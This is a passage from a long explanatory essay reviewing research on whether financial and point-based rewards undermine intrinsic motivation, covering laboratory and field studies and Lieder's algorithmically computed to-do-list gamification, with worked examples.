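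Research on motor learning gives reason for caution. Trainers thought they had good evidence that people learn movements better when they control their own practice, a claim that also draws on the idea of autonomy. *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs*, a later meta-analysis, attributes a substantial part of the apparent benefit to selective reporting and small samples. The experiments on rewards come largely from the same era of small samples, so they may have the same problem.

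The best remedy would be a large preregistered replication. Several laboratories would publish their methods and analysis plans in advance, then repeat the puzzle or drawing experiment with a few hundred people in each group. No such replication has come to light, though one may exist. The 128 experiments in Deci's analysis all date from 1971 to 1996, before preregistration became common in psychology.

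Howard and Slemp (2026), in *Why we need a living meta-analysis of self-determination theory*, propose a permanent public database to which researchers keep adding results, including unexciting ones that journals reject. It already holds about 30,000 effect sizes from more than 2,000 articles. These came from earlier meta-analyses, but not Deci's or Cameron's, so the database can't yet help with the dispute over rewards. If someone added the experiments from Deci's and Cameron's meta-analyses, a reader could move the bookmark study from one category to another and see how the results changed, but would still have to decide which category was right.

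The meta-analyses are also limited to the experiments that have been run. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, point out that virtually all the pooled experiments measured how long people persisted at simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing. The participants were children or students who had no particular need to do the activity. Exercise and study take effort, their benefits come late, and people often have their own reasons to continue after the reward stops. These differences could change the result.

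## What happens in the field when payments stop

Researchers have paid people to go to the gym, give up smoking, lose weight, read books and take medicine, and some kept measuring their behavior after the payments stopped. If the laboratory effect carries over to real habits, people who were once paid should end up doing less of the rewarded activity than people who were never paid. In an essay for Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches marketing, Oleg Urminsky writes that 18 field studies collected by his former doctoral student Indranil Goswami all found either no lasting effect or a modest benefit.

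*The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement* (Goswami, 2016) lists a study in which undergraduates could earn $100 by going to the gym eight times in four weeks. In the seven weeks after the offer ended, they went about 0.67 more times a week than students in the control group. Another result on the list doesn't fit Urminsky's summary. Students who had been able to earn $10 for passing a test attempted about two fewer questions on the next test than other students. The researchers measured behaviour immediately after the reward, as laboratory researchers often do, whereas those in most of the other studies waited weeks or months.

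### A dip of about ninety seconds

Goswami and Urminsky (2017), in *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement*, tested whether this difference in timing could explain why laboratory and field results disagree. They recruited adults online and gave each of them 30 choices between a short maths problem and a 30-second video of entertaining television adverts. Each problem was to find two numbers in a grid that added up to 10, a task that people in a pre-test rated as fairly enjoyable. Nobody earned anything extra for the first eight choices or the last 12. For the ten in between, half the participants earned 5 cents for each problem they solved, and they knew that the offer covered only those ten choices.

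In the first experiment, with 77 people, the paid group chose maths 88% of the time while payments were available, compared with 61% for the unpaid group. On the first choice after payments ended, 53% of the paid group chose maths, compared with 72% of the unpaid group. That gap alone would suggest crowding out, but over all 12 unpaid choices the groups were almost level, at 66% and 65%.

Goswami then pooled ten experiments with the same design, covering 1,098 people. The table gives his estimates of the gap between the groups in the last round.

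| Choice after the payments ended | Paid group minus unpaid group, in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 1st | −19.6 to −10.6 |
| 2nd | −12.6 to −4.8 |
| 3rd | −7.8 to 0.0 |
| 4th | −4.3 to +3.6 |
| 7th | +0.9 to +8.7 |
| 12th | +1.7 to +10.7 |

The measured effect depends on how long the researcher keeps observing. Using the midpoints of these ranges, the first choice alone shows a loss of 15 points, the first three choices show an average loss of 9, and all 12 choices show an average gain of about 1. Most laboratory studies used one free-choice period and recorded how long people continued the task. That design can't distinguish someone who picks up a magazine for a short rest and becomes absorbed in it from someone who has stopped liking puzzles.

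Another of Goswami's experiments shows how a short dip can become a long one. After the paid round, people had to choose one activity for the entire last round. In the paid group, 43% committed to maths, compared with 60% of the unpaid group, although this difference was only marginally significant. When the paid group first had an undemanding 90-second break, 64% committed to maths. The day rewards end may therefore be the worst time for an app to ask users to renew a subscription.

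Goswami and Urminsky think engagement dips after payments stop because people want a rest after working harder than usual, and several of the experiments support this. An easy break removed the dip, but a break in which people had to make choices didn't, although choosing should have restored any autonomy they had lost. Paying people to watch videos caused no dip. When participants were paid 50 cents and knew that others had received 5 cents, they chose maths 74% of the time in the unpaid round, compared with 53% in the control group. Under cognitive evaluation theory, the largest payment should do the most harm.

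In the most direct test, a computer set how many maths problems people did in the middle round, so that the paid and unpaid groups worked equally hard. After nine problems out of ten, both groups dipped to about the same level, 41% and 42%, so payment made no difference once effort was equal. A self-determination theorist could reply that both groups had lost autonomy because the computer chose for them.

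These experiments have a narrow scope. The final round took about six minutes, and the participants were already earning a fee for taking part and would never see the task again. A wish to rest also can't explain the drawing experiment, because those children had at least a week to recover. Goswami's results show that a short test can give a false sign of crowding out in adults. It takes studies lasting months to show that habits survive after a reward ends.

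### Health habits

The psychologists Marianne Promberger and Theresa Marteau looked for such studies in health. In *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, they compared the health studies with the experiments that had found crowding out, and identified two conditions under which it tends to appear. One is when people are already highly motivated to do a simple task, as with children who love drawing. The other is when people's interests conflict and someone has been putting others' interests ahead of her own. For example, about half of the people in one survey said they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, but only about a quarter did when the question included compensation.

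Most health habits meet neither condition. Programmes usually pay people who rarely do the healthy thing, and the main conflict is between what a person wants tonight and what she wants for next year. A payment can help her do what she already intended to do. Succeeding may also make her feel more capable, which supports motivation according to cognitive evaluation theory.

The trials in the review fit this account. Across 19 trials of paying people to quit smoking, the paid groups did no worse than the unpaid groups after the money stopped, and in the largest trial they were still doing better at 15 months. Nine weight-loss trials found no difference at follow-up. In another trial, children who got stickers for eating a vegetable ate more of it than the other groups up to three months later, and liked it no less than children who had tasted it without a reward. The one contrary result came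 from a programme in Malawi that paid people to avoid HIV infection. After the payout, risky sexual behaviour rose by nine percentage points among men and fell by seven among women. The researchers suggested that the money had let men buy sex and let women avoid selling it, which would not be a change in motivation.

Most of these trials recorded only behaviour, so an equal result at follow-up could mean, for example, that some people formed a habit while others lost interest. We also can't learn much from them about the woman who already runs three evenings a week. She enjoys running, so she is more like the children who liked drawing than like a smoker who wants to quit. Health programmes can choose whom to pay, but an app that gives points to every user will reward many people like her.

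*Do incentives undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Czaicki, Dow and colleagues, 2018) measured motivation directly in a Tanzanian trial of adults with HIV who were short of food and had recently started treatment. Some received cash and others food, worth about $11 a month, for up to six months if they kept their clinic appointments. A comparison group received only the usual nutritional advice. Patients rated five reasons for taking their medicine, such as that it fit their life goals, on a scale from 1 to 3.

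The average score rose from 2.79 at the start to 2.91 after six months, when the payments ended, and to 2.95 after a year. This doesn't show that the payments raised motivation, because scores in the comparison group also rose by 0.19 points over the year, compared with 0.16 in the cash group and 0.22 in the food group. Patients may become more committed to a treatment as it makes them feel better.

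The result is evidence against a large loss of motivation. After adjusting for patients' starting scores and other characteristics, Czaicki and colleagues estimated that the cash group's change differed from the comparison group's by between −0.06 and +0.07 points. But most patients had started near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences to appear, and only 32 people in the comparison group answered after a year. The questionnaire measured whether people endorsed their reasons for taking the medicine, which is called internalisation in self-determination theory. Hardly anyone takes HIV drugs for enjoyment, so the trial gives some reassurance about autonomy but didn't test whether payments reduce pleasure in an activity.

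Six months after the payments ended, patients in the cash group were also still more likely to stay in care and take their medicine. In interviews, patients said they had used the support to pay for travel to the clinic. Payments of that kind work by removing an obstacle, whereas points in an app rarely cover travel costs.

### Paying pupils

Schools are a harder test, because learning is meant to be interesting and pupils don't choose to attend. Fryer (2011), in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, reports randomised trials in 203 schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago, with about 27,000 pupils and $9.4 million in payments. Roland Fryer, an economist at Harvard, varied what the money depended on:

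| City | Pupils | What earned money |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Second grade | $2 for each book read, after passing a short quiz on it |
| New York | Fourth and seventh grade | Up to $25 or $50 a test, depending on the score |
| Chicago | Ninth grade | $50 for an A, $35 for a B and $20 for a C in core subjects |

On average, the payments had no detectable effect on state test scores in any of the cities. Dallas pupils who took the reading test in English showed the clearest gain, at 0.17 standard deviations. Fryer also gave pupils a standard questionnaire on intrinsic motivation and found little evidence of a decline.

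Fryer designed the trials to detect effects of at least 0.15 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller loss of motivation. He also measured motivation with a questionnaire, the measure on which laboratory researchers find the least harm. The obvious behavioural test was whether the Dallas children read fewer books for pleasure once the $2 payments stopped, but Fryer had no comparison because he couldn't collect figures on how many books children in the unpaid schools read.

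In the 2010 version of the paper, Fryer concluded that paying for inputs such as reading raised achievement, while paying for results did not. Urminsky writes in the Chicago Booth essay that the gains in Dallas had halved by a later test, after the payments had stopped, and were no longer statistically significant. This is fading rather than crowding out, because the paid children did not fall behind the unpaid ones. In slides for The Hamilton Project (2022), Fryer advised schools "Don't believe incentives destroy intrinsic motivation", which goes further than his trials can support. He also told them not to think that the effects go away afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the halving in Dallas.

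The Fordham Institute's *Better incentivizing student achievement* describes a trial with rewards closer to what apps offer. A $3 trophy with public recognition raised pupils' test scores, though $20 raised them more, and a reward that arrived a month after the test had no effect. The pupils' later scores on low-stakes tests showed no sign of crowding out. NCTQ's *What money doesn't appear to be buying* describes a Houston study by Fryer in which fifth-graders, their parents and their teachers were paid for progress in maths software. Maths results improved but reading results suffered, and the payments had little impact on intrinsic motivation. The children seem to have moved their effort towards whatever earned money. A coach that awards points for one habit could likewise draw effort away from habits it doesn't track.

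### The day-care fine

The best-known field evidence for crowding out involves a penalty. Parents at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late parents for four weeks and then introduced a fine for twelve weeks (*A Fine is a Price*, 1998, a draft of the article they published in 2000). Six centres had the fine and four did not, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary, *A Fine Is A Price*. The fine was 10 shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late, according to the economics blog Today in Econ (2007).

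More parents came late once the fine was in force. Gneezy and Rustichini then abolished it, but lateness stayed above its original level. The usual explanation is that parents had tried to be on time because they felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting. The fine put a price on her time, and parents who paid it felt entitled to be late. Their sense of obligation didn't return after the fine was removed.

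The study has a comparison group and a removal phase, which most incentive research lacks. It covered only six fined centres in one city, so it can't show how common the effect is. It also concerns a different kind of motivation, because parents had been punctual out of consideration for someone else, not enjoyment. The loss of that consideration fits Promberger and Marteau's condition of a conflict of interest.

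Some coaching apps involve such a conflict, though most don't. Suppose two colleagues agree to run together on Tuesdays, and each turns up because the other would be waiting. If their app starts deducting 20 points for a missed run, one of them may decide on a wet evening that losing 20 points is a fair exchange for staying at home. Removing the deduction later may not restore her feeling that missing a run lets her colleague down.

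### Do payments improve performance at all?

*Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies of how much financial incentives improve performance at school, at work, in games and in activities such as giving blood. This is a different question from whether incentives crowd out motivation, though the results can be mistaken for evidence that they do. The paper converts each estimate to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely payment and performance are related when other factors are held constant.

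The raw average was 0.046. Statistically significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Correcting for this bias brought the average down to about 0.02, at which payment would account for 0.04% of the remaining variation in performance. Cala and colleagues then estimated what the studies would have found using the methods Cala's team considered best. The estimate was −0.009 for field experiments, with a range from −0.080 to 0.063, and 0.072 for laboratory experiments.

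These figures mostly describe behavior while a reward is on offer, but psychologists measure crowding out after the reward ends. A points scheme could leave a runner's weekly total unchanged while it lasts but lower it once the points stop. Cala and colleagues note that most of the experiments were too short to show any harm after the payments ended.

Crowding out could still be one reason the effect is so small, if lost interest cancels out most of what the money adds. Payments should then work better on dull tasks, where there is no interest to lose, but Cala and colleagues found similarly negligible effects on dull and interesting tasks. They also suggest that rewards may distract people from the task, or that the experiments measured performance badly. An average across blood donation, exam grades and laboratory games can also hide cases where payment works well, such as the gym study.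 The finding weakens the case for designing a coach that accepts some later harm in return for better performance now, because the improvement may be very small.

### What people infer from a bonus

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2003 that a bonus can put people off a task because of what they infer from the offer. Their model assumes that the person offering the bonus knows something about the task that the person doing it doesn't. A teacher, for instance, knows which chapters pupils find hard. Since people usually offer rewards for unpleasant or difficult tasks, a pupil offered one for reading a chapter may conclude that the chapter is worse than she thought.

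In the model, a person acts if

p(V + b) ≥ the cost she expects

where p is her chance of success, V is what success is worth to her, b is the bonus, and the cost includes effort and boredom. A larger bonus raises the left side. If she takes it as a sign that the task is hard, it raises the right side too.

Suppose a beginner is deciding whether to start a chapter of a Spanish course. She values finishing it at 20, thinks she has an even chance of finishing, and expects the effort to be a burden of 9 on the same scale. The app offers a bonus of 6.

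| Situation | p(V + b) | Expected cost | Does she start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Bonus, and she infers nothing from it | 0.5 × 26 = 13 | 9 | Yes |
| Bonus, and she infers that the chapter is hard | 0.5 × 26 = 13 | 11 | Yes |
| The bonus ends, and she still thinks so | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 11 | No |
| Bonus, and she infers that the chapter is very hard | 0.5 × 26 = 13 | 14 | No |

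If the bonus raises her expected cost by more than 1 but no more than 4, she studies while it lasts and stops when it ends. In the app's statistics, the bonus would appear to have worked. A fall in p can have the same effect. If she takes the bonus to mean that the app doubts her ability, and her estimate of her chances falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the left side is 10.4 with the bonus and 8 without it. She again studies only while the bonus lasts.

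Deci's cognitive evaluation theory predicts the most harm for people who already enjoy an activity. But they know what it is like and have little to learn from a bonus. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the people at risk are beginners, who can't yet judge the task or their own ability. The harm may correct itself, since a beginner who works through the task will find out how hard it is. Urminsky raises a similar objection to the popular version of the argument, in which children decide that an activity must be dull because an adult is bribing them to do it. He doubts that teenagers need a bribe to judge whether a puzzle is interesting.

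Goswami summarises the model but didn't test it. His participants tried a sample maths problem and then made eight unpaid choices between maths and videos before he offered them any money. He designed the experiments this way so that participants would already know the task and have little to infer from the payment. His finding that 50 cents did no harm therefore doesn't show that a large bonus is safe for someone new to a task.

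The model implies a problem for AI coaches that personalise bonuses. If an app gives every user 20 points for a chapter, a learner can't infer anything about herself from the points, though she might infer that the task is unappealing. But suppose an algorithm sets each bonus according to how likely the user is to give up, and she discovers that she gets 80 points for a chapter that earns her friend 20. She could reasonably conclude that the software, which has records of all her mistakes, has predicted that she will struggle.

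None of the studies above tested this, so it is only an inference from the model. It would apply only if users knew the bonuses were personal and believed the algorithm had judged them correctly. A learner who thought the app was choosing amounts at random, or trying to keep her subscribed, would learn nothing about her Spanish from the bonus. Researchers could test the idea by giving two groups of beginners the same large bonus and telling only one group that the software had chosen it for them personally, then stopping the bonus and counting how many people in each group started the next chapter.

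## A to-do list whose points are computed by AI

In the studies so far, a researcher or teacher decided how much each action should earn. In 2019 Falk Lieder, Owen Chen, Paul Krueger and Thomas Griffiths used a planning algorithm to decide instead. Their software takes a to-do list, works out how much each task is worth in the long run, and converts that value into points. They call the method optimal gamification. Gamification means adding points, levels, badges or similar elements to an activity that isn't a game.

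The method is meant to reduce procrastination. Useful work often takes effort now and brings benefits later, while television is enjoyable immediately, so people who give too much weight to the present choose television. The points reward actions immediately for their later benefits, so that the best action also looks best now. Badly chosen points could lead people to do work that achieves nothing except earning points. To prevent this, Lieder's team used a theorem from machine learning that restricts which points a designer may add.

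### How the algorithm values a task

The algorithm treats a to-do list as a Markov decision process. This is a description of the situations a person can be in (states), the actions open to her in each, where each action may lead, and what it costs or pays at once. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward she can still expect from there if she makes the best choice at every step. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

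V(s) = the largest r + γV(s′) among the available actions

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. If the next state is uncertain, the algorithm takes an average. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Lieder's team interpret it as the probability that the person can keep collecting rewards. For example, a company might go bankrupt before an employee gets the promotion they are working towards.

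Suppose a woman has a report to write. Outlining it takes 3 units of effort. Writing it then takes 5 units and brings a reward of 20. She can also watch television, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the day. Let γ = 1, so later rewards count in full. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the day, when the value is 0 because there is nothing left to gain. Once she has an outline, writing is worth 20 − 5 = 15, more than the 1 from television, so V(outlined) = 15. At the start, outlining is worth −3 + 15 = 12 and television is worth 1, so V(start) = 12.

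If she looks only one step ahead, she compares −3 with 1 and turns on the television.

### The shaping theorem

Pseudo-rewards are points that a designer adds to the costs and benefits an action already has. Lieder's team set them equal to the change in value that an action brings about:

f = γV(s′) − V(s)

| Choice | Immediate reward | Points added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline, at the start | −3 | 15 − 12 = 3 | 0 |
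| Television, at the start | 1 | 0 − 12 = −12 | −11 |
| Write, after outlining | 15 | 0 − 15 = −15 | 0 |
| Television, after outlining | 1 | 0 − 15 = −15 | −14 |

With the points added, she chooses correctly at each step without thinking ahead. This works in any such problem because the total for an action is r + γV(s′) − V(s), and V(s) is the same for every action available in that state. The totals therefore rank the actions by r + γV(s′), as the Bellman equation does, and the best action's total is always zero.

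The shaping theorem, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, also covers people who plan ahead and add up all their points. It allows any function Φ of the state in place of V, such as a rough estimate of progress. With γ = 1, the points along a plan cancel:

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Every plan begins in the same state, so if Φ is zero once the day is over, every plan collects the same number of points. In the example, she collects −12 points whether she writes the report (3 − 15) or watches television (−12). Adding these points to the real rewards of 12 and 1 gives 0 and −11, so the gap is still 11. The same cancellation works when γ is below 1. The converse of the theorem also holds, in that no other form of points is safe in every possible decision problem.

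The cancellation also stops people from earning extra points by undoing and redoing work. If she deleted her outline, she would lose 3 points, and redoing it would only restore them.

### Two experiments with a flight game

In the first experiment, players flew an aeroplane between six cities. Each city offered two flights, each with a fixed profit or loss. After every flight, the round had a one in six chance of ending. The best route was a loop of four flights with returns of +140, −30, −70 and −30, a gain of 10 per lap. Most people avoided the flight that lost 70 and so left the loop.

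Lieder's team recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the results of 186. They added different pseudo-rewards to the prices on the map but scored everyone using the true prices. Two of the medians in the table come from an early version of the work, which Lieder and Griffiths presented in 2016 in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*.

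| Prices on the map | People | Median points per round |
|---|---|---|
| True prices | 50 | −18.75 |
| Adjusted using V | 47 | +5.00 |
| Adjusted using a rough estimate of V | 40 | −5.00 |
| 50 extra for each flight towards the most profitable city | 49 | −21.25 |

In the group whose prices were adjusted using V, the best flight from every city showed +2 and every other flight showed 0 or less. The bottom row shows the kind of bonus a designer might choose by intuition. It broke the theorem's rule because it included no penalty for flying away from the profitable city. Players learned a shorter loop that collected the bonus twice per lap but, at true prices, earned 140 − 70 − 70 = 0. In one city, they chose the best flight less often in their last rounds than in their first.

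These players saw only the altered prices, so they didn't know that anyone had added points. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation can improve people's choices, but it doesn't show how people react to being rewarded.

The second experiment, with 316 people in the analysis, used the same game with small dollar amounts and stars that had no cash value. Without stars, the median player lost $0.73 per round. When the stars showed the price and the pseudo-reward already added together, the median player gained $0.17. When the stars showed only the pseudo-reward, so that players had to do the addition, the median player lost $0.50, which was not a reliable improvement over playing without stars.

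The instructions for the successful version told players that they could earn the most by always taking the flight with more stars. The stars worked as advice, and nothing suggests that players valued them for their own sake. In Deci's terms, they were mostly informational rewards, the kind that should harm motivation least.

### Two experiments with a to-do list

The third experiment was closer to ordinary work. Participants got an online to-do list of five writing assignments and ten days to finish them. Those who completed all five earned $20, while those who stopped short got $3 for each hour's worth of completed work. The computed points showed how much closer each assignment would bring a person to the $20, so harder assignments earned more points. Of the 120 people who signed up, 111 created an account.

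| What the list showed | People | Finished all five |
|---|---|---|
| No points | 29 | 58.6% |
| The same points for every task | 28 | 53.6% |
| Computed values, shown as points | 28 | 78.6% |
| Computed values, shown as virtual dollars | 26 | 92.3% |

Overall, 85.2% of people with computed values finished, compared with 56.1% of those with no points or equal points. This is a large effect, and it can't come simply from having points on the screen, since equal points didn't help. The evidence for points alone is weaker. Without the dollar version, 22 of the 28 people with computed values finished, compared with 32 of the 57 others, and the difference is only borderline significant. People working for $20 may well pay more attention to values shown in dollars.

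The benefit came almost entirely at the start. Of the people given computed point values, 87% finished a first assignment, compared with 60% of the others. After that, the values made no clear difference, because about 95% of those who finished one assignment finished all five.

The fourth experiment tested whether points could also keep people away from useless work. The list now had ten assignments, divided between two projects that each took about an hour and a half. One project paid $20 and the other $1. One group saw no points, and another saw points in proportion to each assignment's length. The third saw computed points, which were positive for the $20 project and negative for the $1 project. The reported percentages imply about 43 to 45 people per group.

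| Points | Worked on the $1 project | Average number of its tasks completed | Finished the $20 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 1.00 | 34.9% |
| By length | 41.9% | 1.47 | 37.2% |
| Computed | 11.1% | 0.38 | 42.2% |

Computed points clearly reduced wasted work. But the differences in the last column could be due to chance, so the third experiment's main result did not repeat. Lieder's team think the five extra assignments lowered completion in every group and made any difference between groups harder to detect.

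Neither experiment had a group that received plain advice, such as a note that the second project wasn't worth the time. A minus sign next to a task means much the same thing. If a note worked as well as points, there would be no reason to use points and take on whatever risk they carry.

All these participants were also writing for strangers for pay, and each stood to earn $20 whether or not they saw points. Few of them probably had much interest in the assignments to begin with. As a test of crowding out, the experiment resembles the laboratory studies that used dull tasks, where both camps found no harm from rewards.

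### Points and the freedom to choose

Lieder's team expected the objection that points might feel controlling. They replied that points leave people completely free to choose, whereas software that tells people what to do would probably undermine their intrinsic motivation, because it conflicts with their need for autonomy. The exit survey in the fourth experiment asked participants how freely they felt they could choose their tasks and how much they felt the website was manipulating them.

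| Points | Median rating of autonomy | Median rating of intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 1.75 |
| By length | 4.9 | 1.50 |
| Computed | 6.2 | 0.50 |

The group with computed points gave the most favourable ratings on both questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Lieder's team concluded that gamification had no effect on autonomy or intrusion, but the sample is too small to support that. Their test statistic, F(2, 46), implies a sample of 49 people, well under half of those in the experiment. The other tests on the survey imply that 12 of them had seen no points, 18 had seen points by length, and 19 had seen computed points. By the power calculation used earlier for the laboratory experiments, a comparison of 12 people with 19 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation.

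The survey was also optional, and people who disliked the website were probably less likely to fill it in. Those who answered reported more motivation to complete the tasks with computed points than without points. But this rating combines interest in the work with the wish for points and for $20, so it could rise even if interest fell.

The reply about freedom has a further weakness. The children in the drawing experiment were free to refuse the certificate, and Deci's students were free to leave the puzzles alone. The important factor in cognitive evaluation theory is pressure, and both camps in the dispute over rewards found that performance rewards can increase it without changing people's sense of choice. A question about choice could therefore miss the problem, although the question about manipulation comes closer to it.

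Lieder's team worried that people who can rely on points might stop planning ahead, and so choose badly once the points are gone. A preliminary follow-up experiment suggested that this might not happen as long as the environment stays the same, but they left open whether it would happen in a different one. The experiment tested people's decisions, so it could not show whether people who remembered which task was best had lost interest in doing it.

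### What the theorem assumes

The shaping theorem compares two versions of the same problem, one with points and one without, and the immediate reward r is the same in both. If r includes how much a person likes a task, the theorem assumes that there is no crowding out, because crowding out would change how much she likes the task and therefore change r.

Suppose the woman with the report also enjoys reading articles about her field. An evening's reading gives her 2 in enjoyment and saves her 4 in work later, while television still gives her 1. She reads even if she looks only one step ahead, because 2 is more than 1. The algorithm calculates the value of her evening as 2 + 4 = 6. After it adds pseudo-rewards, reading comes to 2 + (4 − 6) = 0 and television to 1 + (0 − 6) = −5. Reading is still the best choice, as the theorem guarantees.

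She uses the app for two months and then cancels it. Suppose that by then she has come to think of reading as something she does for points, and her enjoyment has fallen from 2 to 0.5.

| | Reading, at once | Reading, including later benefit | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| After the app | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Reading is still the better plan, at 4.5 against 1 for television. But if she looks only one step ahead, she now compares 0.5 with 1 and watches television. The app has left her worse off than she would have been without it, although the points never rewarded a wrong choice. If she had been reading only for pleasure, with no later benefit, the best plan itself would have changed to television, because she would now enjoy it more than reading.

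These numbers are invented and show only that computed points could reduce enjoyment without contradicting the theorem. The claim by Lieder's team that their method will never incentivise counterproductive behaviour is true only if people's tastes stay fixed.

A designer might try to fix this by including her interest in the description of each state, so that the algorithm counts a drop in interest as a loss. But points would then affect which state comes next, and the theorem assumes that they don't. The designer would also need to know how much each point reduces her interest, which nobody has measured.

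The team's plans could make the problem harder to see. *Computing Optimal Incentive Structures*, a project page from the research network ELLIS, describes an aim to personalise incentives through inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers what people want from what they do. Given data on the woman's two months with the app, when she read every evening, the software could infer that she loved reading.

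### Longer lists and positive points

The original method was too slow for real to-do lists. Each task is either done or not done, so a list of n tasks has 2ⁿ possible states, and 30 tasks give more than a billion. In *Optimal to-do list gamification*, Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2021) split the problem into goals and the tasks within each goal. The same 30 tasks, split into five goals of six, then need only 2⁵ + 5 × 2⁶ = 352 states. In their speed tests, an exact method took 193 seconds for 16 tasks, while the new method handled 800 tasks in about the same time.

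In exchange for this speed, the method sometimes misses the best plan. It finishes one goal before starting another, so it can miss a deadline that a person would meet by switching between goals. The program also multiplies users' time estimates by 1.39, because people tend to underestimate how long work takes. Stojcheski and colleagues connected it to CompliceX, a research version of a productivity app, but they tested only its speed and reliability, without users.

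They also changed the point values that users see. In the original formula, the best task earns zero points, which is not encouraging. The final step towards a goal can have a negative pseudo-reward, as writing the report did in the example. To avoid this, they made collecting the reward a separate, automatic step after the last task. They also added a constant to every task's points so that the whole list sums to the value of the user's goals, and said this preserves the best plan.

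Whether it does depends on how the list ends. Suppose the woman's list also includes reformatting the report's headings, which costs 1 in effort and achieves nothing. Its pseudo-reward is zero, so its total is −1. Now add 12 to every task:

| Plan | Real value | Total after adding 12 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, write | 12 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| Outline, reformat, write | 11 | 12 + 11 + 12 = 35 |

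The constant doesn't change how the options rank at any one step, so a person who always picks the task with the most points still outlines and writes before she reformats anything. But a person who wants the highest total now gains by doing the useless task, which the shaping theorem was supposed to prevent for people like her.

Lieder and Griffiths had tried to show that adding a constant b is safe with a formula that subtracts b/(1 − γ) from the potential Φ, which is undefined when γ = 1. Even with a smaller γ, the formula only works if the constant keeps being added after the work is done, and no to-do app awards points forever. The flight game avoided this problem because every route had the same expected number of flights, and so earned the same extra points. On a to-do list, some plans have more tasks than others. Stojcheski and colleagues fix the total for the whole list, which stops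 users from raising their score by adding items, but a useless item on the list can still earn points.

Another difference is that the theorem covers points on every possible action, while an app can attach them only to the actions it lists. In the original example, watching television loses 12 points, but leisure isn't an item on a to-do list, so the user never sees that penalty.

A second version can recommend giving up. *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a goal worth 5,000 needs about 505 units of time but has only 50 left. Most of its tasks get about −400 points. Once the user has finished her other goals, the highest-scoring option is to stop working, which a coach that rewarded every completed task would never suggest.

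Users of this version can also enter an "intrinsic reward" for each task, which is what the task is worth to them apart from any larger goal. This is the closest the software comes to representing intrinsic motivation. The software doesn't change this number, however many points the user later earns for the task. Consul and colleagues tested the method on 28 invented lists, and it did as well as the exact solution on all of them. Their test user was a simulation that always did the task with the most points and could not lose interest.

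### Field trials of computed points

The best evidence on what happens when computed points stop comes from a trial about drinking water, reported by Lieder, Chen and colleagues in *Gamification of Behavior Change* (2024). They recruited 132 people online to use a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. Each person chose a daily moment to drink water, such as the first bite of lunch. For 21 days the chatbot asked whether they had done it. One group received reminders, praise and computed points, another received reminders and praise, and a third received only a neutral reply.

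The algorithm represents the strength of a habit as a number s between 0 and 1. Each success raises s by a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, and each failure lowers s by a tenth of its current value. A success earns about 13 × (1 − s) points. Someone who drank water on two of the previous seven days starts at s = 2/7, so she earns 9 points if she succeeds on the first day and loses 4 if she fails.

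The points for success shrink as the habit strengthens, which is one way to decide when to stop a reward, but the penalties grow at the same time. A user with a well-established habit earns a point or so for drinking and loses about a dozen for forgetting. By then, the chatbot's incentives are mostly threats of losing points, which would count as controlling under cognitive evaluation theory.

During the 21 days, people with points drank their water on 14.7 days on average, compared with 11.6 in each of the other groups. Reminders and praise alone made no difference. In the two weeks that the chatbot asked about after the points stopped, the three groups reported drinking equally often. Self-reported habit strength had risen by about the same amount in every group.

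The result is neither a lasting benefit nor crowding out by the definition used here. The experiment is more informative than those from 2019 because it has a removal phase and comparison groups that never had points, but with about 40 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Lieder and colleagues asked about behaviour and habit, but not about enjoyment or pressure, and few people drink water at lunch out of interest. They accept that points don't foster intrinsic motivation and may sometimes undermine it, though they also cite research in which points increased a behaviour without affecting intrinsic motivation.

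*Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work* (Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach in a desktop app that detects distraction. Users set a goal for a period of work and list the programs and websites it requires. A user who drifts off to watch a video loses 2.5 points, then 1.3 more every seven seconds until she returns, which earns her 1 point. An alarm sounds when she loses points. She always loses more points by drifting off than she earns by returning, so she can't gain points by getting distracted on purpose.

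In a field experiment over several days, Wirzberger and colleagues found that people stayed more focused and reported more self-control and more motivation for their tasks, though motivation for a task is a broader measure than interest in it. Users choose their own goals, which should support autonomy, but an alarm every few seconds is hard to describe as anything but pressure. Wirzberger and colleagues also review similar tools, including one that showed people how much time they had spent distracted. It improved productivity, but there was no sign that the effect lasted after the tool was withdrawn.

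### Gamification Box

A more recent experiment used videos instead of points. *Gamification Box* (Ozaslan, Sadraddini and Marti, 2026) describes a program that switches automatically between study periods and breaks with something the user enjoys. The user chooses the reward and sets how much break time each study period earns. The program doesn't calculate the long-term value of a task.

They asked 118 people, mostly students, to memorise 20 meaningless syllables such as "Zob". The task took five minutes, with three one-minute study periods and two one-minute breaks. During the breaks, the reward group watched a YouTube video they had chosen, and the control group watched a public service advertisement.

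| Measure | Chosen video | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
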